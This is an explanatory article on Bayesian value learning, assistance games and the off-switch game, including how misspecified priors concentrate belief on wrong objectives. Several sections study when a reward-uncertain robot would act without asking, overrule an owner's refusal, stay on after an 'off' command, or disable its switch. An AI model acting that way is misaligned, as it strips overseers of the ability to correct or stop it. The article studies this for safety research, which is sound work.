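# Bayesian value learning when the true objective lies outside the prior's support

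## Agents that must learn what they are meant to value

In Bayesian value learning, an AI system learns its objective instead of having the designer specify it. The system starts with a probability distribution over possible objectives, treats human behaviour as evidence about which is right, and acts as well as it can in the meantime. Such a system is a reward-uncertain agent, meaning that it maximises a reward (a number that scores outcomes) without knowing the function that produces the number. One fairly obvious weakness is that the right objective may not be among those the designer included.

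The more common method is to fix an objective and let the machine optimise it. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we give a purpose to a machine we cannot easily interrupt, we had better be sure it is "the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) starts from that warning and adds a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again indefinitely, and making the robot more capable does not help because it would only repeat this cycle faster.

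Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of that work, has proposed three principles to replace the fixed objective. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty matters most here because it gives the machine a reason to heed a person who objects. A machine with a fixed objective has no such reason, except as far as the objective requires it, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, connects this point with deception and manipulation. An uncertain machine can treat the objection as evidence about its own goal, so it has reason to watch people, ask them questions and let them turn it off. A model called the off-switch game makes the last of these reasons precise.

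### Updating on what people do

The agent learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the hypotheses before it sees the evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one, which gives the posterior.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a kitchen as their example. A person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and cannot tell the robot which, so the robot has to work it out from the ingredients the person prepares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot expects the following at each step:

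| The person wants | Bread | Meat | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sandwich | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| soup | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each dish. The person then prepares a tomato. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 for soup and 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for a sandwich, so the posterior probability of soup is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. A second tomato multiplies the odds of soup by five again, which raises its probability to 25/26, or about 0.96.

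The table is the robot's human model. It gives the probability the robot assigns to each human action under each possible objective. Researchers seldom fill in the table by hand and usually use the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). The value is how good the action is under the objective being considered, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action.

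### The cooperative game

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's rewards by watching what they do, was already an established technique before 2016. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using it to build a helpful machine. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that learns its owner wants coffee might come to want coffee itself. The second is that the technique assumes the person acts as though nobody were learning from them, which rules out teaching.

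Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which later writers also call an assistance game, is a game between a human and a robot. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, a discount factor for later rewards, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players share. The parameter θ determines what is rewarded, and Θ is the set of its possible values. At the start, θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At each step both players act and receive the same reward, and the robot must infer what is rewarded from the human's behaviour.

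The example in the original work is a person who makes office supplies and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. A person working alone would make two paperclips, because they are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two paperclips concludes that the person favours paperclips and makes 90 more, for a joint total of 47.84. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The person therefore does better by giving up 0.04 on the first two items to show the robot that the preference for paperclips is slight.

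Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the game has an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ. A single distribution over Θ therefore captures everything the robot needs from the person's past behaviour. This makes the game far easier to solve, but it also makes the contents of Θ very important.

### What the prior leaves open

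With CIRL, the designer does not have to specify a reward function but, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out, must specify a prior over reward functions instead. This is a gain because the prior only has to include the true reward function among the candidates, but the designer can still get the prior wrong.

The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses it does not rule out. In a finite list, these are the hypotheses with probability above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, and zero times any likelihood is zero, so no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis outside the support.

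For a continuous quantity, a point belongs to the prior's support if every interval around it, however narrow, has positive probability. The point itself can have probability zero. Under an even spread over the numbers from 0 to 1, the probability that θ is exactly 0.52 is zero, as it is for every other single value. But the interval from 0.51 to 0.53 has probability 0.02, the one from 0.519 to 0.521 has 0.002, and evidence can concentrate belief around 0.52 as tightly as one likes. Now suppose a designer feels sure that people prefer staples and spreads the prior evenly from 0 to 0.4. If the true value is 0.52, this prior is harmful because it gives zero probability to everything above 0.4, and no evidence can move the robot's belief there.

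The prior can also exclude the true objective because θ leaves out something the owner cares about. If the owner dislikes the machine's noise, for example, no value of θ expresses that preference, so widening the prior over θ does not help.

A similar problem arises in moral philosophy. A person unsure which moral theory is correct may assign credences (degrees of belief) to several, say 0.6 to utilitarianism and 0.4 to a theory of individual rights, and weigh them all when deciding what to do, but the correct theory may not be among them.

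### Four different faults

A reward-uncertain agent may serve the wrong objective because its prior excludes the true one. Three other causes produce much the same behavior but call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them. The kitchen example can illustrate all of them.

Suppose the person wants a tomato salad, which is not among the robot's hypotheses. After two tomatoes the robot is 96% sure of soup, just as it would be if soup were right, and further tomatoes only make it surer. Such systems probably exclude the true objective as a rule. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by the first author of an early paper on assistance games, remarks that the reward functions a designer writes down almost certainly do not include a person's true preferences. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more radical worry. If some human values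 are truly incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then a person has no single utility function to discover, and an agent whose every hypothesis is a utility function cannot consider that possibility. Berlin's view is open to dispute, but the agent has this limitation whether or not he was right.

Poor prior weights are a milder problem, in which the true objective is on the list but starts with too little probability. If the robot gives soup one chance in a thousand, two tomatoes raise that only to about 2.4%. Enough evidence would eventually correct this, since a fifth tomato would make soup the most likely objective, but the recipe uses only two.

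Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, worked out a case of this sort exactly. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and the person can add the next block at the side or on top. The shape the person wants requires a block at the side, while either move is equally good for the other shape. The robot assumes that people choose evenly among their best moves, so it considers a block at the side twice as likely under the true goal, and seeing one doubles that goal's odds. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.3 in the true goal, it reaches only 0.46 and finishes the wrong shape. Whenever more than two thirds of its initial belief rests on the wrong goal, neither of the person's moves can stop it. Their remedy changes the human model and keeps the prior. The robot reads the person's move as a deliberate signal, and the person can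 then steer it from any starting belief. The same failure can therefore be attributed to the prior's weights or to the human model, depending on which one a designer is willing to change.

A wrong human model can also mislead the robot when the list is complete and the weights are fair. Suppose someone who always sets out the tomatoes first, because they are nearest, wants a sandwich. The robot, still relying on its table, is 96% sure they want soup. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, measured how far standard assumptions can differ from real behaviour by comparing simulated house-builders in the video game Minecraft with real players. Two simulations that chose actions purely for reward, one of them an approximation to the Boltzmann model, completed 79% and 82% of a house in three minutes, while the real players completed 25%. Simulations trained on recordings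 of people's play predicted individual moves much better. A designer can instead make the robot uncertain about the human model too, but that uncertainty has its own support. The robot in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) spreads its belief over a fixed bank of behaviour models and cannot identify behaviour from outside the bank.

The term misspecification covers both an incomplete list of objectives and a wrong model of the human, since in each case the agent's model does not match the world.

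The remaining fault lies in the data. In the table, meat has probability 0.25 under both dishes, so a robot that sees only meat learns nothing, however much it sees. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, either because they don't care about the laptop or because they have too much else to attend to. In the paper's model, the importance of each feature and the attention the person paid to it enter the likelihood only as a product, which is zero in both cases. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot separate the two explanations, but asking the person can. The robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations with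 those in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than random questions did.

### Where such agents exist

Robotics researchers regularly use the textbook version of Bayesian value learning in experiments. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a delivery robot scores a route by a weighted sum of features such as its length and the kinds of ground it crosses. The robot starts with a uniform prior over the weights, shows a person two routes, asks which is better, and updates by Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann human model. The prior's support includes every trade-off among those features, but not the preferences of a customer who cares about something else, such as keeping the robot away from a school at closing time.

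For years assistance games were small, with perhaps ten possible objectives in a grid of squares. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger one, in which an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, and there are about 10^400 possible plans. Exact Bayesian updating is infeasible at that size, so a neural network learns to predict from the player's actions which block belongs at each location, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated player, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the player's own actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with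 a guarantee for repeated games of this kind. In the long run, the human and assistant together earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also shows that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

Developers build the leading language models differently, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fine-tune a model on good examples. People then compare pairs of its answers, the developers fit a reward model to those choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. The comparisons produce a single reward function, with no explicit distribution over objectives for the model to revise as it talks to someone. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rewarding well-rated single answers discourages a model from asking what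 the user meant. The *Post-mortem* argues that this cruder method won because assistance games were too hard to apply to large models.

A language model can say that it is unsure, and developers can train it to ask clarifying questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by having one model play the user and another the assistant. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explores similar training for users who will answer only a limited number of questions. Such training teaches a model to ask, which is different from holding a prior over what the user wants.

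The closest approach to CIRL with language models so far is REVOIR, a procedure wrapped around an existing model and described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026). The model proposes a handful of things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the trouble to the user. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked less the longer they reasoned. All the users were simulated, so it is unknown how well these results carry over to people. The support of REVOIR's belief is also tiny, with only five candidate intents at a time in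 one of the experiments, but unlike the delivery robot, it can propose new candidates after each reply.

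## Why uncertainty about the objective gives an agent a reason to defer

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a machine still has this reason when it is unsure what its goal is. They studied a minimal model with one robot, one person and one decision.

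### The game and the incentive

The robot is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel for its owner. The action is worth U to the owner, and U may be negative. The owner knows U. The robot does not, but it has probabilities over the values U might take, and it wants whatever is best for the owner. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the owner, which yields U.
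- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The owner then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Waiting is what deference means here, since it lets the owner's decision override the robot's own best guess. Write π(u) for the probability that the owner lets the action go ahead when it is worth u, and E for an average taken over the robot's probabilities. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

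Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Suppose the owner never errs, and so allows the action whenever U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Let G be the robot's expected gain, the average of U with every negative value counted as zero. Let L be its expected loss, the average of −U with every positive value of U counted as zero. Acting at once is worth G − L, because the robot takes both the gains and the losses. Waiting is worth G, because the owner blocks the losses. Not acting is worth 0, so the incentive to defer is G − max{G − L, 0}, which equals the smaller of G and L.

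Neither G nor L can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. This is the first half of Theorem 1 in *The Off-Switch Game*. The second half is that waiting is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful, because G and L are then both above zero.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through Russell's example of a robot booking a hotel. The robot thinks the booking's value U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10, the midpoint. If the robot asks first, it expects approval with probability 0.6, and an approved booking has an average value of 30, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The difference of 8 is the expected loss L, which the owner's veto removes.

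The argument works only if the owner's decision depends on U. If the switch went off at random, say because of lightning, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried adjusting the robot's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this made the robot, at best, indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Their own robot has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the owner's use of it gives the robot information about U.

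### A result about the robot's own belief

Every average in Δ uses the robot's probabilities, and the true value of U does not appear. The theorem therefore describes what the robot will want to do given its beliefs, and it holds whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

Deferring can protect the owner even when the true value lies outside the support of the robot's belief. Suppose the robot spreads its belief about the booking's value U evenly from −10 to 90, but U is actually −200. Because the robot gives a little probability to harm, it still strictly prefers to ask, and the owner says no. The owner only has to tell the robot whether U is above or below zero. As long as the robot trusts that answer completely, it does not need to have considered how bad the booking could be.

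Suppose the robot is certain that the booking is worth 20, but the owner would hate it. Then L and Δ are both zero. The robot expects approval, so it expects 20 whether or not it asks, and is indifferent between the two. If it asks, the owner stops it. But a small change can end this indifference. If the robot thinks its owner wrongly refuses one good proposal in ten, asking is worth only 18, so it books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that for a robot that is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the owner is perfectly rational.

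A robot therefore stops deferring only if it has both some confidence in its beliefs about the objective, even false ones, and some doubt about its owner's judgement. If it is uncertain enough about the objective, it can still have reason to defer to an owner who makes many mistakes.

### When the person may be mistaken

Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is nearly certain about what it should do, while the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach.

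To see how the two considerations trade off, they assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 then gives the incentive as

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here C is the event that the owner corrects the robot, by stopping an action it would have taken or allowing one it would have dropped. Pr(C) is the probability the robot assigns to C, and |μ| is how far its best guess lies from zero. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were random, like the lightning.

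The first term, the product of π′ and σ², is the benefit to the robot of being corrected by an owner who knows something about the action's value. π′ is the slope of π, or how much the owner's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, so a steep slope means that the owner's decisions track the action's value. The variance σ² measures how uncertain the robot still is about that value.

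The formula follows from a standard property of the normal distribution: E[U·π(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting this leaves σ²E[π′] minus μ times the probability that the owner says no. If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so the difference is σ²E[π′] minus |μ| times the probability that the owner says yes. In both cases, that probability is Pr(C).

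For an owner who follows the Boltzmann model, π(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−βu)), so E[π′] = βE[π(1 − π)]. (The original paper uses β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β there means a less reliable person.) An owner who flips a coin has β = 0, which makes the slope zero and Δ equal to −|μ|/2. As the robot grows more certain, σ² and the first term shrink, but the second term remains as long as the owner sometimes errs. If the owner tended to stop the better actions, the average slope would be negative and the robot would never defer.

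Bell-shaped beliefs and Boltzmann errors are convenient but often unnatural assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) avoid both in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. In terms of G and L, their result is that if the owner wrongly refuses a good action with probability ε₁ and wrongly allows a bad one with probability ε₂, waiting is worth (1 − ε₁)G − ε₂L. They present this as covering any pattern of human error, but it is exact only if the chance of a mistake does not vary with how much is at stake. People are probably more careful when the stakes are high.

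If both error rates equal ε and the robot leans towards acting, waiting beats acting as long as ε is below L/(G + L). The two hotel cases that Neth discusses give very different limits:

| Robot's belief about the booking | Acting | Waiting, if the owner never errs | Δ | Error rate that ends deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | about 31% |
| Evenly spread from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | about 1.2% |

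In the second case the robot is 90% sure that the owner would like the hotel. It still prefers to ask a faultless owner, but only by half a unit. Neth shows that an error rate slightly above 1.2% is enough to make it book without asking. An error could be a bad decision, but the robot could also mishear "no" as "yes", or the owner could lie about what they want, perhaps even to themselves. For any error rate above zero, the robot stops deferring once it is confident enough.

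A designer might try to make a robot defer more by making it less confident than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated population of customers, in which the robot receives a noisy signal of what each one wants. Inflating the robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior, and less as its uncertainty rose above that. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that hardly knows what its customer wants will often propose the wrong thing. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

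### Good's theorem and the difference between learning and deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a well-known theorem about the value of information. The theorem is that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

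The first hotel case shows why. Each entry below is what an option contributes to expected utility when the owner gives that answer:

| | Owner says yes | Owner says no |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 18 | −8 |
| Don't book | 0 | 0 |

A robot that chooses now must pick one row and add across it, which gives 10 or 0. A robot that hears the answer first can pick the best entry in each column, which gives 18 + 0 = 18. Adding up the best entry of every column can never give less than the best single row. In symbols, if g(j,k) is the contribution of act j under result k, then

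Σₖ maxⱼ g(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j,k)

The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result turns out to be.

The proof is short, but it relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* lists several. The experiment must be free and must not change the situation. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, as Costello does in an Abbott and Costello film Skyrms recalls, fails the second condition because the test uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects his captor to plant a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows has good reason to refuse the experiment.

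Neth argues that real AI agents may well fail these conditions and so may not value learning. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because it might be misleading. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also refuse free information. Designers might want either kind of agent, because many people are themselves averse to risk and ambiguity. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated agent should assign some probability to updating incorrectly. However small that probability is, there is some situation in which the agent would maximise expected utility by refusing free information. Neth does not estimate how often such situations would arise in practice, and the question remains open.

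His other argument grants every one of Good's assumptions. Take the second hotel case again and let the owner's answers be wrong 2% of the time:

| | Robot hears yes | Robot hears no |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 39.68 | 0.32 |
| Don't book | 0 | 0 |

Booking is now the better option in both columns. The robot started out so confident that even after hearing "no", it expects to do better by booking, because the refusal may be a mistake. If it is free to choose after hearing the answer, it books either way and expects 40, the same as without asking, so Good's theorem holds with equality. But deferring commits the robot to obeying, which means giving up the 0.32 in the right-hand column and reduces its expected payoff to 39.68. A robot can therefore be willing to listen but unwilling to defer. This difference doesn't show up in the original game because a robot that trusts the answer completely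 would choose to obey it anyway.

Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior is right to overrule an owner who is probably mistaken. But if the prior is strange, the same calculation leads the robot to overrule an owner who is right. Once answers can mislead, whether the robot obeys depends on its prior, and a correct prior is presumably as hard to write down as a correct reward function. Ryan Carey, whose work Neth cites in passing, found that a wrong model can cause failures of deference in much the same way. The stakes can be far higher than a hotel bill. Neth borrows from Russell the example of a machine that is confident enough to carry out a plan to stop climate change without asking, even though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange.

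Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He treats this line of work as one standard solution to the problem of designing capable agents that shut down on request. He argues that a person's request to stop is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if the person can convey how worried they are. Because a catastrophe would do so much harm, even a modest rise in its probability should make many agents prefer to shut down.

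Suppose the robot in Neth's example also allows a 1% chance that the booking is a disaster worth −1,000, and its beliefs are otherwise unchanged. Acting is still worth about 30, so the robot still leans towards booking. But its expected loss has risen from 0.5 to about 10.5, and it now defers as long as the error rate is below about 21%. Thorstad's argument therefore works well for an agent that already considers the catastrophe possible. If the catastrophe is outside the support of the agent's prior, no request to stop, however emphatic, can raise its probability.

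### When the robot knows things the person does not

So far the owner has known everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and kept the others, including a perfectly rational person and a robot with exactly the same payoff. In their main example a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The robot has a piece of code that is either legacy or modern, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

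| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so the person refuses, while on version 2.0 it is +2, so the person agrees. The overall expected payoff is 1. The pair can do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the person then knows that the code is modern, and refuses it on version 1.0, where it would crash the computer. The expected payoff rises to 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is faultless.

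The robot can always defer without loss if the person has all the information it has, as in the original off-switch game. If the robot instead has all the person's information, it never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found that a robot can defer less to a better-informed person. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best robot always asks when the person can see only the first digit. When the person can see the whole version number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. Seeing the whole number lets the person identify the one disastrous combination, but only if the robot's questions are always about the same type of code, so the robot has to stop asking about the other type.

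The robot can also defer less when it has less information or can send a few more messages before it acts. A robot that can tell the person everything it has seen, however, can always defer. Similar reversals occur even if the person ignores what a question implies, so signalling between the two doesn't fully explain them.

Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that bypasses a person only when this maximises the person's payoff in the model can still be a concern, because that payoff may leave out part of what the person cares about. The strategy that maximises it is then not necessarily the one the person would want. Garber and colleagues say they do not know how often examples like theirs arise outside the model.

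### Repeated play and the cost of asking

The off-switch game lasts one round, so if the owner refuses the robot's only proposal, a robot that is off does as well as one that sits idle. Suppose instead that there are a hundred rounds and several things the robot could propose. The owner refuses the first and tells the robot to switch off. The robot now believes that this proposal was bad, but switching off would give up 99 rounds in which another might be welcome. It does better to stay on, do nothing for a round, and then propose something else. This is fairly mild disobedience, since the robot still does not carry out the action the owner refused.

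A third possible answer, "wait", fixes the problem if the owner never makes mistakes. An owner who valued any of the robot's other actions would say "wait", so a robot that hears "off" can conclude that nothing it might do is worth more than zero. But over many rounds the owner has to judge long plans with many branches, and people make more mistakes about those than about single steps. The more mistakes the robot expects, the less reason it has to obey. The robot could break its plans into small steps and ask about each one, but then it would have to ask constantly.

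In the original model, asking a question doesn't reduce the owner's utility, and Garber and colleagues note that its main results require this. Someone whose household robot asks permission before picking up each mug will soon stop using the robot. If each question reduces the owner's utility by c because it takes time and attention, the robot should ask only when Δ is greater than c. If c is 1, the robot would still ask in the first hotel case, where Δ is 8. It would not ask in the second, where Δ is 0.5, even if it believed that the owner never made a mistake.

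Both versions of the game also assume that the robot can learn about U only from the owner's decision. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this as a condition on the result, because a robot that could get the same information elsewhere might disable the switch, consult that other source, and then decide what to do.

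## Where belief settles when the truth lies outside the prior's support

A robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident about its objective, even if the confidence is misplaced. Bayes' rule compares the robot's hypotheses only with one another. So even when the true objective is not among them and every hypothesis is wrong, enough evidence usually makes the robot almost certain of the one that predicts the evidence best.

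### How evidence selects a hypothesis

Suppose a robot repeatedly offers to tidy a room, and its owner says yes or no each time. The robot considers two hypotheses about what the owner wants. Hypothesis A predicts a yes 80% of the time, and hypothesis B predicts a yes 30% of the time. The owner's real objective, C, is neither of these. Under C, the owner says yes 60% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others.

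A yes multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and a no multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition: a yes adds 0.981 to the log odds and a no subtracts 1.253. Over many answers, the average change per answer approaches its expected value, which depends on the true rate:

0.6 × 0.981 − 0.4 × 1.253 ≈ 0.087

The log odds therefore tend to rise by about 0.087 per answer, without limit.

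The same reasoning works for any true distribution p and any two hypotheses q_A and q_B. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, divides both likelihoods by the true probability of each answer, which splits the expected change into two parts:

Σ p(y) log[q_A(y)/q_B(y)] = D(p‖q_B) − D(p‖q_A), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly q predicts data drawn from p. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. After n answers, the odds of A against B are roughly the prior odds times exp(n[D(p‖q_B) − D(p‖q_A)]), so belief moves towards the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

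In the example, the divergence of A is 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.105, and B's is about 0.192. If the robot starts at even odds and the share of yeses matches the true rate, the odds for A are about 79 to 1 after 50 answers and 6,200 to 1 after 100. The prior weights affect only the starting point. A robot that began at 1,000 to 1 in favour of B would still favour A by about 6 to 1 after 100 answers.

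These are typical odds, and individual runs vary widely. A is ahead only if more than about 56% of the answers are yes. With a true rate of 60%, B is ahead by chance about a third of the time after 50 answers, nearly a quarter after 100, and less than 1% after 1,000. In about 13% of runs, the owner says yes to 54 or fewer of the first 100 offers, and the robot then favours B by more than 100 to 1. If the true rate had been 80%, as A predicts, the log odds would have risen about six times as fast and such mistakes would have been very rare.

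The odds depend only on the difference between the two divergences, so they do not show whether either hypothesis fits well. After 60 yeses in 100 answers, the robot favours A by 6,200 to 1, although the probability of a count that low under A is less than four in a million. In a starker case described by Liang, an agent is sure that a signal appears either with some probability q above one half or with probability 1 − q, but the signal in fact appears every time. The agent grows more confident in q even though the observed sequence becomes less and less probable under its model. It also grows more confident that the signal will appear only a fraction q of the time in future.

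The selection also doesn't depend on how good it would be to act on each hypothesis. Two objectives might predict almost the same answers about tidying and still recommend very different actions when more is at stake, so acting on the better predictor could do more harm. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that the hypothesis with the smallest divergence is often of no interest in itself, but that in some models it is also the best one for another task, as in standard linear regression, where it gives the smallest squared prediction error. There is no comparable general guarantee that the hypothesis that best predicts someone's answers is the best one to act on for their benefit.

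### Berk's theorem and its conditions

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, almost all of the posterior probability ends up on the hypotheses in the prior's support that have the smallest KL divergence from the true source of the data. He called this set the asymptotic carrier. If it contains only one hypothesis, belief concentrates on that hypothesis, which statisticians call the KL projection of the truth onto the model. If it contains several, the theorem does not determine how belief divides among them, and Berk gave an example in which belief never settles.

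Maximum likelihood, a non-Bayesian method that picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, approaches the same point. Fortunati, Gini and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models*, trace that result to Peter Huber in 1967 and its interpretation in terms of KL divergence to Hirotugu Akaike in 1972.

For a short list like A and B, the theorem needs little more than independent observations from one unchanging source and a best hypothesis with finite divergence. A hypothesis has infinite divergence if it rules out something that happens, and the first such event reduces its probability to zero. If every hypothesis on the list rules the event out, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no answer. The requirement of an unchanging source is harder to meet when a robot learns from people, because they get tired, change their minds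 and react to what the robot does. Extensions of the theorem cover data in which one observation depends on earlier ones, but they need additional assumptions.

When the hypotheses form a continuous range, the proof must also show that no bad hypothesis fits the data well by chance. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a version with explicit conditions. The set of parameters must be closed and bounded, and the prior density must stay above some positive level throughout the set. The likelihoods must vary continuously with the parameter and must not differ too much from the true probabilities. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of any closed set of parameters that includes none of the best-fitting ones falls exponentially with the number of observations, and it falls faster the worse the set's best member fits.

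The proof has three steps. First, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value for all parameters at once, so with enough data the divergences determine which parameters fit better. Second, the bad set is closed and contains no best-fitting parameter, so every parameter in it has a divergence that exceeds the minimum by at least some fixed amount. Third, the prior gives some probability to parameters close to the best ones, and these eventually outweigh the whole bad set. For instance, if the robot had spread its belief evenly over all yes-rates from 0 to 40% and the true rate were 60%, its belief would concentrate near 40%, the highest rate it can consider.

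Some models are too flexible for a fixed number of parameters to describe, such as one that allows any smooth curve. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to these. They assume that the model contains a best-fitting distribution P* with finite divergence from the truth, and they choose a distance εₙ that shrinks towards zero as the number of observations n grows. Two further conditions then do most of the work:

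- The prior must give a probability of at least exp(−Lnεₙ²), for some constant L, to distributions that predict nearly as well as P*. "Nearly" here means within about εₙ².
- The model must not be too large. It must be possible to cover the distributions at any given distance from P* beyond εₙ with at most exp(nεₙ²) convex sets, each of which the data can distinguish from P*.

The posterior probability of everything further from P* than a fixed multiple of εₙ then goes to zero.

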